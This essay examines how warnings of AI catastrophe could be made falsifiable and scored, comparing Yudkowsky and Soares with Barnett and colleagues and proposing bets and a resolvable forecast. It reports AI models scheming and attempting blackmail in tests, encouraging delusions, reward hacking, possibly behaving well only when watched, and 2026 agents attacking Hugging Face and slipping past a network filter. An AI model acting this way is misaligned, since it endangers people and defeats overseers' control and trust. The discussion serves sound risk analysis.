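Yudkowsky and Soares draw a line between "before" and "after". Before it, the AI can't kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the line, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it.

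No AI so far has crossed this line, so none has met the condition. Scoring is difficult because nobody can watch an AI cross it. "It would succeed if it tried" describes something the AI may never do, and a superintelligence that never tries leaves the world looking much as it did before. If people wait for events to show where the line was, they will record a crossing only when everyone dies, which makes the warning circular again.

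Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to rule in this way. They describe the weak AI as unable to escape onto the internet, improve itself or invent new kinds of biotechnology. A resolver could look for these abilities in an AI that has done no harm. If Yudkowsky and Soares said which of them, at what level, would put an AI past the line, then humanity's survival five years after an AI passed it would count against them.

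Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through the same middle ground. In that period an AI could resist control in some circumstances but not others, so people could see problems and correct them. They make the same point about genetic engineering for intelligence, which would produce many generations of slightly enhanced people before it produced anyone who could defeat everyone else.

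A comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post, replies that the line is between failures you can learn from and failures that kill the observer. Even if progress from one to the other is gradual, you still have to generalise across the gap. The dam wall poses the same problem, because readings taken at low water didn't show its breaking point.

Gradual progress would still provide more readings, taken closer to the breaking point, which should change the estimate. But the book's online appendix compares AIs to captive dragons that will roast their owners when they are grown, however slowly they grow. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Problem*, thinks that a three-year period of work on near-human AI would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. Like the dam's engineer with partial repairs, a warner can give one probability for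 a transition of a few months and another for a transition of three years. If the two are the same, the warner agrees with the appendix that a slower transition would not reduce the risk.

### The charge that nothing could refute the warning

Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about how training works should make testable predictions about the AIs that people have already trained. If it makes them only about superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

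Barnett and colleagues add that the evidence we do have points the other way. Millions of people use AIs every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. OpenAI's language models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which Barnett and colleagues attribute to the ordinary work of releasing models, noticing problems and patching them, not to a breakthrough in alignment. An AI might be hiding its motives, but so might a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, and nobody suspects poison without specific evidence.

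The record of improvement is evidence, but mostly about cases where the warning's condition has not yet been met, and it has become harder to summarise since Barnett and colleagues wrote. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Barnett and colleagues could reply that a company which finds a fault and holds back the model is doing what they describe.

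They also say both that the theory makes no testable predictions and that the observed behaviour of AIs contradicts it. These complaints cannot both be true of the same theory. The first could apply to the claim that a superintelligence will have alien drives, which nobody can test yet, and the second to the claim that today's training already gives AIs such drives, which is testable and perhaps wrong. The question is whether Yudkowsky and Soares move from the claim about today's AIs to the claim about superintelligence when the evidence goes against them.

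### What the authors say their theory predicted

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that existing AIs support their view. Their online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, accepts that AIs are helpful to most people most of the time, and looks to unusual situations to distinguish a helpful AI from one with odd drives. It lists six kinds of case, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that schemed and attempted blackmail in tests, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. It says these cases look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts.

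The delusions are the most interesting case, because a chatbot may encourage them in a psychotic person even though it will say, if asked, that doing so is harmful.

Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and human-like, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. S.K., a LessWrong user who replied to their essay line by line, points to stranger cases. Some models developed an obsession with spirals, and xAI's Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after its developers apparently told it only not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Few people would respond to that instruction in the same way. S.K. adds that human-like drives would not be very reassuring, since humans have committed genocide. Another reader, discussing the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that an AI's preferences only have to differ from ours to be dangerous.

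Whether a drive is alien or human is therefore a poor question for a scorer, because disaster is possible either way and nobody has said how to tell the two apart. A scorer should also ask whether the rival theory would have predicted the same thing. In the same discussion, a commenter notes that researchers had seen AIs exploit badly designed rewards before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, an AI learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in circles, because it was rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalized for moving away. Everyone in the field expects some such cheating, so finding more of it doesn't support one theory over another.

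An observation can support one theory over another only if its absence would have counted against that theory. Take the theory that today's methods lead to a superintelligence with alien drives, and suppose there was a 60% chance that some model would scheme in safety tests by 2025 if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Scheming in those tests then favours the theory by three to one, and no scheming would have counted against it by two to one (80% against 40%).

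The supplement also cautions that nobody knows how far lessons from today's models carry over to superintelligence. The caveat is reasonable, but anyone who uses it to discount evidence for the theory must also discount evidence against it. Suppose there is only an even chance that today's models tell us anything about a superintelligence's drives, and that if they don't, the chance of seeing a model scheme was 40% whichever theory is right. The overall chance of seeing scheming is then 50% under the theory and 30% under its rival. Scheming favours the theory by about 1.7 to one instead of three to one, and its absence would have counted against the theory by 1.4 to one instead of two to one.

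### The opposite claim has the same problem

The most direct reply to Barnett and colleagues is that the claim "if somebody builds a superintelligence, it will go well" depends on the same unobserved event. Until somebody builds one, neither side can be proved wrong, so a critic can't treat untestability as evidence for the hopeful claim. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that there are good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems, in which case both sides should expect not to see it today. S.K. similarly argues that no current AI could survive without people, so an AI that wanted to be rid of us would gain nothing by trying now.

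These replies support the warning better than they support confidence in it. If neither claim is testable yet, the natural estimate is somewhere in the middle, and the book's title is at one extreme. The forum post *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees with Barnett and colleagues about testable predictions, but doesn't conclude that the risk is small. It cites the disagreement among pessimists, who argue for doom in very different ways, as a reason to be wary of assigning doom a high probability.

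The two claims also differ in whether forecasters can get credit for being right. People can score both claims if a superintelligence arrives and nothing terrible happens, but nobody is left to score either if it kills everyone, which again rewards forecasters for calling it impossible.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed a bet that partly avoids this problem. The sceptic pays the warner now, and the warner pays back more at a deadline if the world is still in order. One proposal was $1,000 now for $2,000 in 2035, plus interest. If the catastrophe were the only consideration, a warner who put its probability above 50% would expect to gain. In practice, other considerations affected the terms. The sceptic put the chance of human extinction this century far below 1% but guessed a 25% chance of not being repaid for reasons unrelated to powerful AI. The warner thought money would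 lose its value after radical changes from AI, possibly including enormous abundance, and so might accept the bet without expecting anyone to die.

The proposed bet also has a date but no condition, so a warner who expects superintelligence in 2050 should refuse it. The bet could instead be called off if no AI reached a specified level of ability by the deadline, in which case the warner would return the $1,000 with interest. If an AI did reach that level and the world survived for a set period, the warner would pay $2,000 with interest. The warner and the sceptic would then be betting on whether the conditional risk is above 50%, although somebody would still have to decide whether an AI had reached the level.

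### Where each side's ruling depends on the outcome

People usually know how an AI behaved when they decide whether it counts as a test. Yudkowsky and Soares have a fair reason to give more weight to bad behaviour than to good. Training rewards a friendly appearance, so we would expect a friendly chatbot whether or not they are right. But this reason applies only to ordinary conversations. They say strange, high-pressure situations reveal a model's drives, so good behaviour there should count against their view as much as bad behaviour would count for it.

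*What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* responds to experimental evidence that good behaviours tend to go together in AI models. It argues that a model may wear a kind mask while something else chooses which mask it wears. That could be right, but the same reply could be made however well a model behaved. A scorer should ask what result would have made the writers lower their estimate.

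Critics of the warnings also discount unfavorable evidence. Barnett and colleagues count millions of harmless conversations as evidence against the theory, but set aside what AIs do when people deliberately craft inputs to make them break their rules, because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face hostile inputs. That assumption seems optimistic about the people who will use it. If a disaster followed years of releasing and patching AIs, a defender of their view could say that the developers hadn't patched carefully enough.

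Suppose the two sides look at the same 1,000 difficult situations, and an AI behaved badly in 100 of them. A warner who accepts 90% of the bad cases and 20% of the good ones as relevant counts 90 bad cases out of 270, a rate of one in three. A critic who accepts 30% of the bad cases and 90% of the good ones counts 30 out of 840, a rate under 4%. Their rates would differ by a factor of about nine even if neither side misreported any case.

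Counting every known failure wouldn't help, because the number depends on who tests for failures. According to the supplement, Claude features in so many of the worrying cases because Anthropic sets up the relevant tests.

The dam's engineer had to say in advance which repairs would be inadequate even if the dam held. Yudkowsky and Soares could likewise say what sort of AI would meet their warning's condition even if everybody survived it. Barnett and colleagues could say what rate of disobedience to developers in a new model would convince them that control was getting worse, and which practices count as the careful iteration they expect to work.

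### "If development is not slowed"

Other warnings depend on the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which researchers realise that their most advanced AI is misaligned, then race on in one branch and slow down in the other. The group's 2026 forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible. The forecasters therefore don't have to predict politics, but scoring them requires someone to judge whether the companies held back.

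OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some AI training in 2026, at least briefly. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, waited until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter, and OpenAI stopped other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*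 (2026). OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Companies had always spent some time on testing that they could have skipped, so the condition "as fast as technically feasible" was not literally true even before the first pause. A resolver who read it literally would void every such forecast as soon as anyone made it.

It makes more sense to ask how much a pause changes the prediction, as the climate researchers did with forcing. One measure of AI progress is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete half the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a two-week halt to all progress would make the tasks about 7% shorter than they would otherwise be and delay a forecast date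 by two weeks. A six-month halt would leave them 35% to 40% as long. A forecast of a milestone within a given year could still hold after the August pauses but probably not after a long halt.

Both figures are calculated as if the whole field had stopped, which it hadn't. On 30 September, five days after news of OpenAI's wider pause, Google announced a new model, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). A pause matters to a forecast of when *any* company will reach a milestone only if it delays the company that would have got there first.

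The forecasters should settle which pauses count before their dates arrive. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2028. If it arrives, they will naturally call the pauses trivial and count the forecast as a success, but if it doesn't, they will be tempted to say that the slowdown voided the forecast. If they voided four out of five misses this way, the best-scoring forecast would be 83% when the true chance was 50%. Sceptics could cheat the other way by declaring a slowdown whenever a milestone comes early and counting every miss.

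Pauses also affect which cases remain to test a warning, as careful dam operators did. OpenAI paused because its agents had misbehaved. If developers pause for reasons like this, a forecast of the risk "if development is not slowed" would mostly cover years in which AIs looked safe. If the warner means the risk of continuing despite bad signs, the wording should say so.

A pause of a few weeks neither meets nor voids the condition in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because they warn about building a superintelligence at any speed and want an international ban until alignment is solved. The OpenAI agent shows that their list of abilities has to be applied carefully. The agent reached an outside chatbot that it wasn't supposed to contact, which is a small escape onto the internet, but it plainly couldn't have killed everyone.

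*AI 2027* is more helpful about a different condition. In a passage that S.K. quotes, it says that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment easier to notice and the story more optimistic. A scorer therefore knows in advance which fact to look for and which way it should move the forecast.

### A version that can be scored

"Scaling without adequate alignment leads to disaster" does not specify the amount of scaling, the standard for adequate alignment, what counts as a disaster or when it would happen. The following version could be scored, though its numbers are only illustrative.

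1. The warning concerns the first AI model that a company trains with at least 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, provided that it finishes by 31 December 2030.
2. Before release, an outside evaluator writes 1,000 new situations and observes what the model does in them. The model fails if, in more than ten, it does something that it calls seriously harmful when someone asks it directly.
3. The disaster is an event, within three years of release, in which the model acts against its developer's instructions and kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $100 billion of damage.
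4. A panel rules on the first two points before release. The warner picks one member, the critic picks another, and those two pick the third. A different panel rules on the disaster.

The second point compares a model's actions with its own stated standards, because Yudkowsky and Soares find a gap between what chatbots say and what they do. The panel therefore doesn't have to settle anyone's ethics. The fourth point addresses the two sides' interests. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader distrusted the founders of Mechanize because they profit from faster AI, and another replied that MIRI's donors pay for the opposite view. Neither side should choose the whole panel.

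The warner and the critic then give a probability for each branch. One branch covers a company refusing the test, because voiding forecasts about untested models would reward companies for keeping the evaluator out.

| Branch | Chance of the branch (both agree) | Warner's risk of disaster | Critic's risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails the test, company releases it | 10% | 30% | 2% |
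| Company refuses the test and releases the model | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Model passes the test, company releases it | 40% | 20% | 1% |
| No such model, or no release, by the deadline | 40% | Void | Void |

The warner's 20% after a pass is worth recording. S.K. says the best models probably know when people are testing them, so a pass may mean only that the model knew how to behave. If a warner gives 30% after a failure and 29% after a pass, the condition "without adequate alignment", at least as this test measures it, barely affects the forecast, and the warner should drop it.

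The outcome with one model will be little evidence about whether 20% or 1% was right, so the rewritten warning also needs a prediction that can be checked earlier and that the two sides disagree on. That prediction should involve new situations, because both sides expect companies to fix known faults. Yudkowsky has said there is a decent chance that companies will get AI-induced psychosis under control with patches that he thinks would only hide the strangeness.

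Suppose the evaluator writes a fresh set of situations at the end of 2027 and gives it to a leading company's newest model and to the model it replaced. The critic, who believes that patching makes models more controllable in general, gives an 80% chance that the newer model's failure rate will be less than half the older one's. The warner, who believes that patching fixes only what developers can see, gives a 30% chance. If the rate is less than half, the result favours the critic by 2.7 to one. Otherwise, it favours the warner by 3.5 to one. By comparison, a quiet year in the epidemic forecasts shifted the odds by about 1%.

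Each side should also say how far the answer would move its forecast. The warner might lower the 30% risk for a failed test to 16% after a yes and raise it to 36% after a no. The critic might lower 2% to 1.5% after a yes and raise it to 4% after a no. Each pair must average to the original figure when weighted by how likely that side thinks each answer is. If the warner also expects the failure rate to halve, the question can't separate the two sides, and they need another question. If they can't find one, the charge by Barnett and colleagues is correct for now, though it applies equally to the critic's view.

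### What the rewriting loses

Because nobody can score a warning of extinction, the rewritten warning predicts a smaller disaster, $100 billion of damage. An AI that waits until it is sure of winning would cause no such damage beforehand, so someone who expects that kind of AI could score badly for years and still be right about extinction. The rewritten warning better fits the view of someone who expects clumsy early attempts, and the two should write different versions.

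Arithmetic operations are easy to count, but the count measures how much computing a company used rather than what the model can do. With better methods, a company might build a far more dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, and the warning would no longer apply. A company could also stop just short of the threshold to avoid the evaluator. Replacing the count with a list of abilities would tie the condition more closely to the change the warning is about, but there would be more arguments about whether a model has those abilities.

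The deadline excludes a superintelligence built in 2040, even though the book's title covers it. The three-year limit excludes an AI that waits four years. The test would pass a model whose own idea of harm had been corrupted.

Yudkowsky and Soares could refuse to sign the rewritten version on any of these grounds and still believe their own. If they refused, a critic's most useful request would be for them to edit the rewritten version, because their deletions would show which part of the warning they think nobody can test in time.
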